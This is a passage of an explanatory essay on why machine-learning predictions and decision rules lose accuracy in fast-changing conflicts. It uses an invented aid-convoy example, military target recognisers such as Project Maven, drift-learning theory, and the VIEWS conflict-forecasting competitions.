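# Why automated predictions and decision rules fail in fast-changing conflicts

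## What automated predictions and decision rules do in a conflict

Armed forces, governments and aid agencies use computer programs to work out what is happening in a conflict, forecast what will happen next and choose a response. Some of these programs act without human approval. For example, an air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at whatever its software has classified as an incoming missile. Most are decision-support systems, which give people analyses, predictions or recommendations and leave the formal decision to them.

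Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which reach an answer through a branching series of questions. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past examples. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compares the two approaches in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study it commissioned. A program with hand-written rules always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to explain, but it cannot handle a factor that nobody encoded. A learned program identifies a missile by how closely the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. Hand-written rules still account for the vast majority of AI in weapons, the engineer and former navy pilot Mary Cummings writes in *What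 Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026).

Automated predictions and decision rules have been used or proposed for tasks ranging from early warning of violence to peace mediation. For early warning, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists forecasts of political instability and of preparations for war among the tasks that officials and companies have proposed for these tools. The American Patriot air-defence battery, which twice fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the battery engages by itself. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) uses the Patriot to show that one machine can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon depending on its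 settings. The paper also describes target development, the work of finding and listing things to attack, in which software can flag a person whose daily movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that the United States uses decision-support systems to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. Leaders and their staffs can use similar software to run war games and compare courses of action. In peace mediation, the software works mostly with text, such as the parties' positions or replies to a public consultation.

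### A convoy chooses a road

An invented example without weapons shows how predictions and decision rules fit together. An aid agency has to move food from a port to an inland town. The north road takes three hours and the river road takes seven. In mid-June, a program helps a logistics officer choose between the two roads each morning.

The program uses incident reports, satellite pictures and messages from drivers up to eight o'clock on Monday evening. Its model learned from two years of similar records, which end in December. At four on Tuesday morning, the program predicts a 4 percent chance that somebody will block the north road that day.

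A percentage does not choose a road. For that the agency needs a decision rule, a fixed instruction that turns an input or a prediction into an action or a recommendation. Its planners wrote one in January. They reckoned that a blocked convoy loses forty hours, while the river road costs four extra hours for certain. If *p* is the chance of a blockage, the north road is the better bet as long as

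*p* × 40 < 4, which means *p* < 0.10.

Ten percent is therefore the threshold, the score above which the rule triggers an action, in this case sending the trucks along the river. The score is 4 percent, below the threshold, so the screen shows "north road" at five o'clock. The officer reads it at half past six and checks the agency's list of cleared roads, which has included the north road since a survey team inspected it in March. She approves the route. The trucks leave at seven and reach a narrow bridge at nine.

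By then the newest data are thirteen hours old. The survey is three months old, the threshold is five months old, and the model's newest training example is nearly six months old. Any one of these can be out of date while the rest are fine.

Suppose a model estimates at four in the morning that there is a 4 percent chance of a convoy's road being blocked, and an armed group puts up a roadblock at eight. The estimate may have been good when it was made, but the situation had changed before the trucks got there. One roadblock is little evidence against the model, since the road should be blocked on about four of every hundred mornings with a 4 percent forecast.

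Now suppose the 4 percent forecast is still accurate at nine, but since April the armed group has kept the trucks it stops. A blockage now loses the agency two hundred hours, so the break-even point falls to 4 ÷ 200, or 2 percent, and the trucks should have gone by the river. A more accurate forecast would not have helped, because the error is in the decision rule, which still uses the figure for hours lost per blockage that planners entered five months earlier.

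Or suppose that the forecast and the threshold are both sound, but the rains in May cracked the bridge. The model estimates only whether people will block the road, and it has no input for the state of the bridge. The list still shows the bridge's result from the March survey. That result is a stored decision, an earlier conclusion that people or programs keep acting on. It is not recomputed each morning, and it has no percentage attached that might make someone hesitate. Press reports blame the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on outdated intelligence, which is a failure of this kind.

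The officer's approval is a weaker check on all of this than it looks, because she sees only the name of a road and an entry on a list. Blanchard and Bruun point out that people can settle parts of a targeting decision, such as general types of target, while designing the system, long before anyone uses it. The ICRC adds that when one program merges many steps that people used to take separately, the user may be left to decide only whether to trust the program. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, makes the user more likely to trust it.

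### Brittleness and the ways conditions shift

Engineers call a system brittle when it fails outside the narrow conditions for which it was built or trained. The glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes brittleness as automation failing at the limits of its design, while machine-learning researchers usually mean worse performance on inputs unlike the training data. A US Air Force targeting algorithm was brittle in the machine-learning sense. It first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to an official's account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the algorithm was right perhaps 25 percent of the time on the second sensor's data.

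Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Write *X* for the signs that a system observes and *Y* for the thing it is trying to predict. A model learns from examples of the two together, and their joint probability splits in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*Y* | *X*) P(*X*) = P(*X* | *Y*) P(*Y*).

The vertical bar means "given". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) applies the standard definitions to software that tracks what students have learned. The definitions differ in which of these terms changes.

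In covariate shift, the system receives unfamiliar inputs because their distribution, P(*X*), has changed, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

The base rate is how common an outcome is among all the cases examined. When it changes, which is called label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but each outcome still produces the same signs. For example, drivers might report an oddly empty north road on 80 percent of the days when somebody goes on to block it, and on 10 percent of other days. If blockages happen on 5 percent of days, a report of an empty road implies a 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent, chance of a blockage. If the conflict worsens and blockages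 happen on 20 percent of days, the same report implies a chance of about 67 percent. A model that still assumes the old base rate will understate the danger by more than half, although the drivers' reports are as informative as before. Changing base rates also make it harder to detect when a model is failing. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that common measures of accuracy change with the base rate even when the classifier has not changed, so an alarm based on the error rate can go off for that reason alone.

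Concept drift is distribution shift over time in which the link between signs and outcomes changes. For example, if a fuel shortage stops people from driving, the road will be empty most mornings, and an empty road that used to be a warning will become close to meaningless. Correcting the base rate does not fix this, because the link between sign and outcome has changed. The textbook definition holds P(*X*) constant, but the fuel shortage also makes empty roads more common, and real conflicts will often mix types of shift in this way.

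*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds adversarial shift, in which someone chooses inputs to make the system err. It also observes that a narrow system handles any of these shifts only when a person notices the problem and steps in, which is slow and expensive.

### Why war is harder than commerce

Much of the confidence in automated prediction comes from business, where it has done very well. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why that success may not carry over to war. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" broadly to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In the convoy case, the 4 percent is prediction,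 and the forty hours and the four hours are judgement.

Machine learning has made prediction cheap. When bread gets cheaper people buy more butter, and by the same logic cheap prediction raises the value of the things that go with it, which are good data and sound judgement. Where people can state their judgement in advance, one act of judgement can govern thousands of cases and automation pays. Where each case needs its own weighing, every extra prediction creates more work for people. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks accordingly:

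| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Automation has the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The top right cell deserves the most attention because a machine there has a precise goal but poor information, so it can efficiently carry out the wrong action.

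*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) still described judgement as a human task that AI could not perform. Language models now compare aims and recommend strategies on request, so that claim is harder to defend than the distinction between judgement and prediction. Whether a person or a model supplies the forty hours, the figure expresses what somebody cares about, and it can go out of date separately from the forecast.

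Lindsay adds that commercial AI works because institutions keep its surroundings orderly through contracts, technical standards, courts and settled business aims, and that war breaks out where such institutions are weak. He checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning. Only tolerance of error looks easier to meet, and even that disappears in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. He still sees some order in war, since armies have routines and enemies share some constraints, so he expects automation to do best where military work most resembles office work.

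Data on war are sparse, because wars are rare and each has features that make it hard to compare with others. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with weather forecasting, which has long records, dense instruments and well-understood physics, but is still reliable only about a week ahead. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that training data can also quickly lose their usefulness once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect.

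An enemy also has an interest in deceiving an AI system. Businesses face fraud, but most of their customers have no interest in defeating the recommendation engine. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI gets good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will change the problem.

People also disagree about goals. The convoy's drivers, its donors and the people waiting for food would each replace the forty hours with a different figure. An army fighting alongside allies faces the same disagreement, with more at stake. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants as lawful targets but fail to account for the reasons to hold fire.

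Finally, feedback comes late or never. An online shop learns within seconds whether a customer clicked, but if the convoy goes by the river, the agency may never find out whether the north road was open, so it cannot check the forecast that diverted the trucks. Some systems get no realistic trial before the day they are needed. The computer scientist David Parnas made that objection to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, and Lindsay thinks it still applies. Users also learn little from one another because militaries, as Cummings notes, are not open about how their systems perform.

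### The case for using them anyway

These problems don't make it safer to work without automated tools. Modern surveillance produces more material than analysts can read. Blanchard and Bruun say a main purpose of decision-support systems is to filter and flag this material, which leaves people time for harder thinking. The ICRC is wary of these tools but accepts that careful use could help armed forces obey the law and reduce harm to civilians. Some states already use computerised estimates of civilian casualties when they plan attacks, and the ICRC suggests building tools that track where civilians are and alert forces to their presence.

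People deciding without automated help also act on poor or outdated information. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The commander responsible for the region said afterwards that his forces had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning who normally comes and goes. Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of War*, cite the strike as a reason to slow decisions down. They doubt that software could have filled the gap from old footage, because the Taliban takeover had changed how people in the city behaved. That seems right, but it is an argument against relying on old patterns, which people do too.

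A logistics officer with no software would probably send trucks up the north road because it was open yesterday. She would be making a no-change forecast, which assumes that the next period will be like the last. Researchers use it as a minimum standard for other forecasts, and it can be hard to beat in a conflict that changes slowly.

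## Why a prediction loses accuracy as conditions change

A learned model depends on the relationships in its training records still holding, so it assumes some continuity, as a no-change forecast does, though less visibly. The aid agency's model might learn from two years of records that blockages on the north road follow rises in the price of fuel. The reason might be that a local commander sent his men out to collect tolls whenever fuel became expensive. The model stores the pattern but not the reason, so if another commander takes over and stops the tolls, it will still predict blockages when fuel prices rise.

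Modern War Institute (2026) compares this kind of learning to a child's. A one-year-old calls every truck a car, while a three-year-old who has seen many more vehicles can tell the makes apart. Algorithms also learn finer distinctions from more examples, up to a point. They can process more material than people can, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

### What a test score measures

Developers usually test a model by setting aside some of the records, fitting the model to the rest and counting how often it is right about the ones set aside. This is a fair test of whether the model has found real patterns or just memorised its examples, but it fairly measures future performance only if the future resembles the records. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) point out in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* that standard learning theory explicitly assumes the training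 examples and the cases used to judge the model all come from one unchanging distribution.

Suppose the agency has 730 days of records and sets aside 73 of them at random to test the model. Nearly every test day then falls between two days the model trained on, with the same commander in charge and the same fuel price. A score of 90 percent means the model would do well on another day from those two years, but it is little evidence of how well the model would do the following June.

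Splitting the records by date gives a more realistic result. The agency could train the model on the first year and score it on each later month separately. If the score is 90 percent in the first month and 80 percent six months later, and 80 is the lowest score the agency can accept, the model is usable for about half a year. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, recommend tests on segments of a dataset for this purpose. They studied software that detects network intrusions and malicious programs for the US Air Force, and found distribution shift in the standard datasets for both. They propose using such tests to estimate a "data decay rate", and from that a shelf life after which the system needs complete retraining.

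The obvious remedy is to train only on recent data, but that leaves less data to train on, which limits how good the model can get.

### Too little data or too old

A simple formula describes this trade-off. In it, *n* is the number of most recent examples that the developers use, and *D* is the drift per example, meaning the most that any rule's error rate can change between one example and the next. The complexity of the model is *d*, usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, one family of rules is "predict a blockage if at least *c* drivers report an empty road". By changing *c*, the agency can give a single morning either label. But if one morning has three reports and another has eight, no value of *c* predicts a blockage on the first and a clear road on the second,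 so *d* = 1.

Leaving out constants, the error is then roughly

error ≈ √(*d*/*n*) + *nD*.

"Error" here means the extra share of wrong predictions compared with the best rule in the same family for today's conditions. The first term is noise, which shrinks as examples accumulate, just as an opinion poll's margin of error shrinks with more respondents. Noise is larger for complex models because a large family of rules is more likely to contain one that fits the past by luck. The second term is staleness, which grows as the window reaches further back into conditions that no longer hold.

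To find the best window, set the derivative with respect to *n* to zero:

−½ √*d* × *n*^(−3/2) + *D* = 0, so *n*^(3/2) = √*d* / (2*D*), and *n* = (*d* / (4*D*²))^(1/3).

Putting the best window into the formula gives about 1.26(*dD*)^(1/3) for noise and 0.63(*dD*)^(1/3) for staleness, or 1.9(*dD*)^(1/3) in total. Noise is exactly twice staleness for any values of *d* and *D*.

If *d* = 1 and *D* = 0.0005, a rule's error rate can move by at most five percentage points over 100 examples. The best window is then 100 examples, and the error is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. With eight times the drift (*D* = 0.004), the best window shrinks to 25 examples and the error doubles to 0.30.

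| Examples used | Noise | Total error at *D* = 0.0005 | Total error at *D* = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | **0.30** |
| 100 | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 | above 1 (no guarantee) |

In the middle row, an agency chooses its window in calm times and keeps it when the conflict speeds up. Its error rises from 0.15 to 0.50, although it could still have achieved 0.30.

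More data would always help if conditions did not drift, and 10,000 examples would bring the error down to 0.01. But when conditions drift by 0.0005 per example, no amount of data can guarantee an error below 0.15.

Since *D* is drift per example, it also depends on how fast examples arrive. Suppose the agency gets one example a day, an online shop gets 10,000, and conditions change equally fast from day to day for both. The shop's drift per example is 10,000 times smaller, so its error is smaller by a factor of about 21.5, the cube root of 10,000. The shop can reach an error of 0.007 using less than five days of data, while the agency needs more than three months of data to reach 0.15. Businesses cope with changing conditions so much better than armies and aid agencies do partly because they get far more examples of each new set of conditions.

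### Where the formula comes from and what it assumes

*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) gives the derivation in three steps. First, a rule's average score on the last *n* examples is close to its true average error under the conditions that produced them, even if those conditions differed from day to day. The gap is the noise term. Second, an example from *k* steps back comes from conditions that differ from today's by at most *kD*, so the window as a whole is out of date by about *nD*/2. Third, this staleness counts twice, because it can make the chosen rule look better than it is and the best rule look worse, which gives a total of *nD*. With the constants set to one, the paper's theorem yields the 1.9(*dD*)^(1/3) above, plus a negligible extra *D*.

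The cube-root result is older than Mohri and Muñoz Medina's paper. They credit the computer scientist Philip Long with showing that an error of this order is achievable, and Rakesh Barve and Long with proving that no method can guarantee a better one. These are worst-case results, so a particular model in a particular war may do better.

The theorems also make assumptions that conflicts often violate. The examples have to be independent, but if a militia seizes the north road and holds it for a week, the agency gets seven records with little more information than one. The learner also has to find out the true outcome of every example, which an agency that diverts its trucks may never do. Finally, *d* has to be small enough for the formula to give a meaningful error. The neural networks that recognise vehicles in photographs have millions of adjustable numbers, so the formula gives errors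 far above one. It can still indicate whether the error will rise or fall, but it is not suitable for computing a tank recogniser's accuracy.

The error also depends on what drifts. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies an easier case, in which the mix of inputs stays fixed and the input always determines the right answer, but the rule connecting them changes. One contradiction is then enough to eliminate a candidate rule, so noise falls roughly as *d*/*n* instead of √(*d*/*n*), and the error is of the order of √(*dD*). With *d* = 1, *D* = 0.0005 and the constants again set to one, the error is about 0.045 instead of 0.15. Data from wars are seldom this consistent. The same empty road sometimes precedes a blockage and sometimes doesn't, so the cube-root estimate is more realistic.

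Until recently, developers had to know *D* in advance to choose the window, and they almost never do. Mazzetto and Upfal developed a method that doesn't require it. The method starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each doubling it compares the newer half of the data with the whole, and it stops when some rule's error rate differs between the two by more than chance would explain. The resulting window is as good as the best one, up to a constant factor. The constant is fairly large (their proof multiplies the noise term by 21), and the comparison is hard to compute for many kinds of model. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) refines the approach for estimating how often each of several categories occurs, using a noise term that depends on the data instead of the worst case.

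Mazzetto and Upfal also show that old examples can stay nearly as useful as new ones even when conditions change often. This happens when conditions swing back and forth within a narrow range, so the changes don't accumulate. The usefulness of old examples depends on how much past conditions differ from present ones, regardless of how often they changed in between.

All this assumes that somebody refits the model every time a new example arrives, but military models can wait much longer. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that approval processes freeze models and that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining. By the third step above, a freeze lasting *k* further examples can add up to 2*kD* to the error. At *D* = 0.0005, an error of 0.15 can grow to 0.30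 after 150 examples, which is five months for an agency that gets one a day.

Pierson still considers the technology mature and blames institutions for the slow uptake. But the technology's maturity is hard to separate from the institutions that use it, because a recogniser that works well when its developers retrain it every week may work badly in an organisation that takes a year to approve each version.

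### Why a sudden break is worse

When conditions change steadily, last week's examples are slightly wrong and last year's are very wrong, so training a model only on recent data keeps the most useful examples. After a sudden break, such as a coup or the collapse of a ceasefire, yesterday's examples may be as wrong as last year's. Only examples collected since the break are good, and at first there are hardly any.

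Suppose conditions on the north road have been stable for 400 days, so the model's error is √(1/400) = 0.05. Overnight, a break of size *B* = 0.15 changes any rule's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. The break is counted twice in the model's error, which can therefore jump to 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.35. If the same change had arrived in 300 steps of 0.0005, the agency could have kept its error at 0.15 or less throughout.

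The agency can now start again with fresh examples only, but with one a day this is slow:

- For the first eight days the old model, bad as it is, has the better guarantee. On the ninth, fresh data alone give √(1/9) = 0.33.
- Getting down to 0.15 takes about 44 days.
- Getting back to 0.05 takes 400 days, if nothing else changes in the meantime.

An agency that always uses its latest hundred examples recovers even more slowly. Forty-four days after the break, 56 of those examples still predate it, and the agency's error can be about 0.27 instead of 0.15.

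In general, training on new data alone works better than including a long archive after roughly *d*/(4*B*²) new examples. Smaller breaks therefore do less harm, but the old data stay useful for longer. With *B* = 0.05, the old data can add only 0.10 to the error, but the developers need about a hundred new examples before they get better results by dropping the old data.

No algorithm can avoid this wait in the worst case. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, for any pattern of change, including a single jump, every learning method has some sequence of conditions under which it does no better, up to a constant, than the best window would. Hanneke and colleagues give guarantees that allow occasional large jumps, but these are also weak just after a jump and strengthen only as new examples come in.

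The lower bound applies to methods that learn only from the examples. A logistics officer who hears on the radio that the ceasefire has collapsed can distrust the model the same morning, without waiting nine days for the data to show it. She may also remember what the road was like before the ceasefire. A window of recent examples loses that information because it always discards the oldest data first, even when the conflict has returned to an earlier state. Mohri and Muñoz Medina propose a more flexible scheme that combines models from different moments and chooses their weights to minimise the error bound.

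### Missiles from above and tanks in snow

A change of sensor or viewing angle can suddenly reduce accuracy, even if the targets stay the same. In the US Air Force test of a missile recogniser, accuracy fell to about 25 percent when the data came from a different sensor at a different angle. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* cites Cummings's explanation that this kind of brittleness appears when training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missile launchers are much harder to get, so some developers generate artificial ones. The US Naval Research Laboratory is studying the problem more directly. According to Naval Aviation News (2026), its researchers change targets methodically and view them with different sensors to learn how an object's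 appearance depends on its material, the weather and the instrument.

The test is old, dating from 2021 according to Air Force Times, and the evidence is thin. It consists of one general's remarks about an experimental program, with no count of the images and no exact score from before the change. It shows that accuracy can drop this much, but not how often it does.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the first algorithms went to Somalia. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson explains that they judged each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's history of the project, reports that more than half of the detections were wrong even after improvements.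 Yet Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 percent a week after combat trials began. The two figures could both be right if they measure different things. A program that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 100 false alarms has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Maven software was not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered more satellite pictures, had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and used the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. By May, Kraus writes, they were frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on their busiest day they passed on 267. An organisation can therefore recover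 quickly from a sudden change in conditions if it can collect new examples quickly, though few wartime situations provide as many examples as a column of tanks on an open road.

The best-known accuracy figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its score fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Air Force Times describes these conditions as bad weather or poor visibility, while the Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* reports that the task was identifying a tank and the low score was for snow. Neither account gives the analysts' score in snow, so some of the drop may come from snow hiding tanks from human analysts too, and only the rest from software trained on too few images of snow.

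These numbers are old and shouldn't be used to judge the current software, but newer ones are scarce. When Air Force Times wrote about Maven's role in the Iran war in March 2026, it still relied on the 2024 figures. Officials now mostly talk about speed. In Breaking Defense (2025), the head of the satellite-imagery agency reports that one unit went from hours to minutes in an exercise, which doesn't measure how often the software was right. Pierson writes that models can outperform people at detection, but gives no score. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, so in this case the opponent causes the shift. Manson writes that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers at sea, but could lose track of a ship when there was spray on the lens.

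A good recognition score would also not show whether strikes hit the right people. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He describes a night in 2019 when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed in the Syrian village of Barisha. An accuracy test would have counted this as a success because the object was a vehicle. American helicopters fired on it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

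### Why confidence stays high

The recogniser's stated confidence in the Air Force test was about 90 percent, but Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the recogniser "confidently wrong".

One might expect software to become less sure of itself on strange pictures. To see why it often doesn't, consider how a typical classifier arrives at a confidence. It adds up the evidence for each label it knows, which gives each label a score, and then converts the scores into shares that sum to one. With two labels, "missile" and "no missile", and scores of 4.0 and 1.8, the confidence in "missile" is

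e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^1.8) = 54.6 / 60.6 = 0.90.

This calculation compares the labels with each other. It does not measure whether the training data contained anything like this picture. The two shares add up to one even if the picture shows something that is neither a missile nor like anything in the training data.

An unfamiliar input can even raise the software's confidence. Suppose a new sensor produces images with stronger contrast, which doubles the scores for both labels, to 8.0 and 3.6. The confidence rises to 0.99, although the software has no more information about the object. Other unfamiliar inputs happen to produce similar scores for both labels, which lowers confidence, but nothing in the method ensures that it falls by the right amount.

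Under concept drift, the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts changes, but a trained model still gives the same output for the same input. For example, a model may have learned that an empty north road suggests a blockage. If a fuel shortage then empties the roads, an empty north road is weaker evidence of a blockage, but the model assigns the same probability as before because the shortage doesn't appear in its inputs.

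Developers can check a model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. They collect past cases in which the model was 90 percent confident and see whether it was right in about 90 percent of them. If it wasn't, they adjust how they convert the model's scores into percentages. This works well on familiar data, but the adjustment is also learned from past cases, so it goes out of date with the rest of the model as conditions change.

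Simpson said the algorithm was not at fault, because the Air Force had fed it the wrong training data. That explains the 25 percent accuracy but not fully the 90 percent confidence, since developers can also build software that checks how unfamiliar an input is and flags uncertain results. Better data would have made this recogniser more accurate on the second sensor, but it could have been just as overconfident on a third.

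Overstated confidence scores may do users more damage than the errors themselves. If a recogniser is right a quarter of the time but shows "90 percent" beside each of a hundred objects, an analyst will expect about ten mistakes when there are seventy-five. An analyst who knew the true accuracy would check everything or switch the system off. Pierson notes that American intelligence and defence organisations have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores, so analysts may have no instruction to treat the scores differently when the sensor changes.

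## How well forecasts of war and escalation have done

Researchers who forecast wars publish how accurate their forecasts were, whereas armies seldom publish how often their recognition software is right. The best-documented forecasting system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed. Every month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Its team has held two competitions for outside forecasters, who found it hard to beat very simple rules such as "next month will be like this month".

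### How a conflict forecast is made

Forecasters divide the world into units. A country-month is one country in one calendar month. A grid-cell-month is one square of a standard map grid, about 55 km on each side at the equator, in one month. For each unit they take the number of people killed, usually from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose staff use news reports to record where each clash happened, who fought and how many died. The VIEWS competitions used deaths in state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government.

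The model also needs predictors, such as population, terrain, natural resources, climate, the economy and earlier violence in the same place and nearby. It learns by comparing the predictors in each past month with the deaths some months later. Long-range forecasts therefore have to use older examples. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) forecast December 2018 from data ending in October 2017. The newest example they could train on was from August 2016, because the data did not cover the deaths fourteen months after any later month.

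Past violence is the strongest predictor of future violence. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, explains that violence tends to perpetuate itself because it leaves behind weapons, grievances and a damaged economy, and that it spreads to neighbouring areas for similar reasons. Recent deaths also reflect conditions that nobody measures monthly, such as the collapse of a local ceasefire. National income and terrain change too slowly to help predict when violence will occur. Von der Maase's neural network used only past deaths but outperformed earlier systems that used many more kinds of data.

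### Why new wars are harder to forecast than continuing ones

Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, conclude that models built on conflict history can't detect an escalation until it shows in the death counts, and can't predict when a new conflict will begin or an old one will end. For example, if a district had 40, 55 and 48 deaths in the last three months, a model that relies on recent deaths would sensibly forecast about 50 for the next. But it would forecast about zero for a district that had no deaths, even if a war was about to start there.

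Outbreaks are also rare. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of grid-cell-months have no recorded deaths. Most of the remaining months belong to wars already under way, so a model has very few examples of a war starting.

Because outbreaks of violence are rare, even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system covers 13,000 peaceful cells, and violence is about to start in 20 of them. If the system detects 80 percent of the outbreaks and raises a false alarm in only 1 percent of the other cells, officials will get 16 correct warnings and about 130 false ones.

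When violence occurs, its scale varies enormously. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that about 60 percent of countries had no conflict deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, while Ukraine had 57,166 and Sudan 10,506. A forecaster's score for a year can therefore depend on a few wars.

Some researchers look for early signs of escalation in the news. Croicu and von der Maase retrained language models on reports about 25 pairs of opponents, and these models forecast escalation and de-escalation better than models that used conflict history. But they chose the pairs with the most news coverage, all of which were already in conflict, so they did not test forecasts of new wars.

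### The first competition

Researchers in the first VIEWS competition forecast how much the number of deaths would change from October 2020 to March 2021. Hegre and colleagues write that most of the models did worse than a no-change forecast on common measures of error. Even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful.

The organisers also combined the entries into one forecast. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that this forecast was significantly better than the average entry. Beating the average entry is fairly easy, because the squared error of a simple average of forecasts can never exceed the average squared error of those forecasts.

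Losing to a no-change forecast sounds damning, but the way researchers score forecasts is partly responsible. Suppose a peaceful country has a 2 percent chance of a war that would kill 500 people next month. A forecaster who knows this might give the expected number of deaths, which is 0.02 × 500 = 10. The no-change forecast is zero. Their average absolute errors are:

- forecast of 10: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 490 = 19.6
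- forecast of zero: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 500 = 10.

The informed forecast scores almost twice as badly as a forecast of zero. Measured by squared error, the informed forecast does slightly better, at 4,900 against 5,000, but random variation in a six-month competition can easily hide a 2 percent difference. The no-change forecast scores well but is useless as a warning, because it never predicts that a war will start.

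### What a single number leaves out

The informed forecaster's problem is that a single number cannot express "probably nothing, but possibly a war". Consider forecasts for two districts:

- In the first, there is a 60 percent chance of two deaths next month and a 40 percent chance of none. The mean is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- In the second, there is a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 99 percent chance of none. The mean is 0.01 × 120 = 1.2.

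An agency that sees only the mean of 1.2 deaths would treat the two districts alike. If it saw the full probabilities, it might keep a surgical team on call for the second district, while the first would never need one. Hegre and colleagues use almost the same example, but with one death in the first district, which makes that district's mean 0.6.

For the second competition, the organisers therefore asked for probabilities. Their main measure of error was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual outcome, both written as cumulative probabilities, added up over all possible death tolls:

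CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, *y* is the actual number, and the bracketed term is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, measured in deaths.

If the stated odds for the second district are correct, three possible forecasts score as follows:

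| Forecast | CRPS if nobody dies | CRPS if 120 die | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 120 | 1.200 |
| The single number 1.2 | 1.2 | 118.8 | 2.376 |
| 1 percent chance of 120 deaths | 0.012 | 117.6 | 1.188 |

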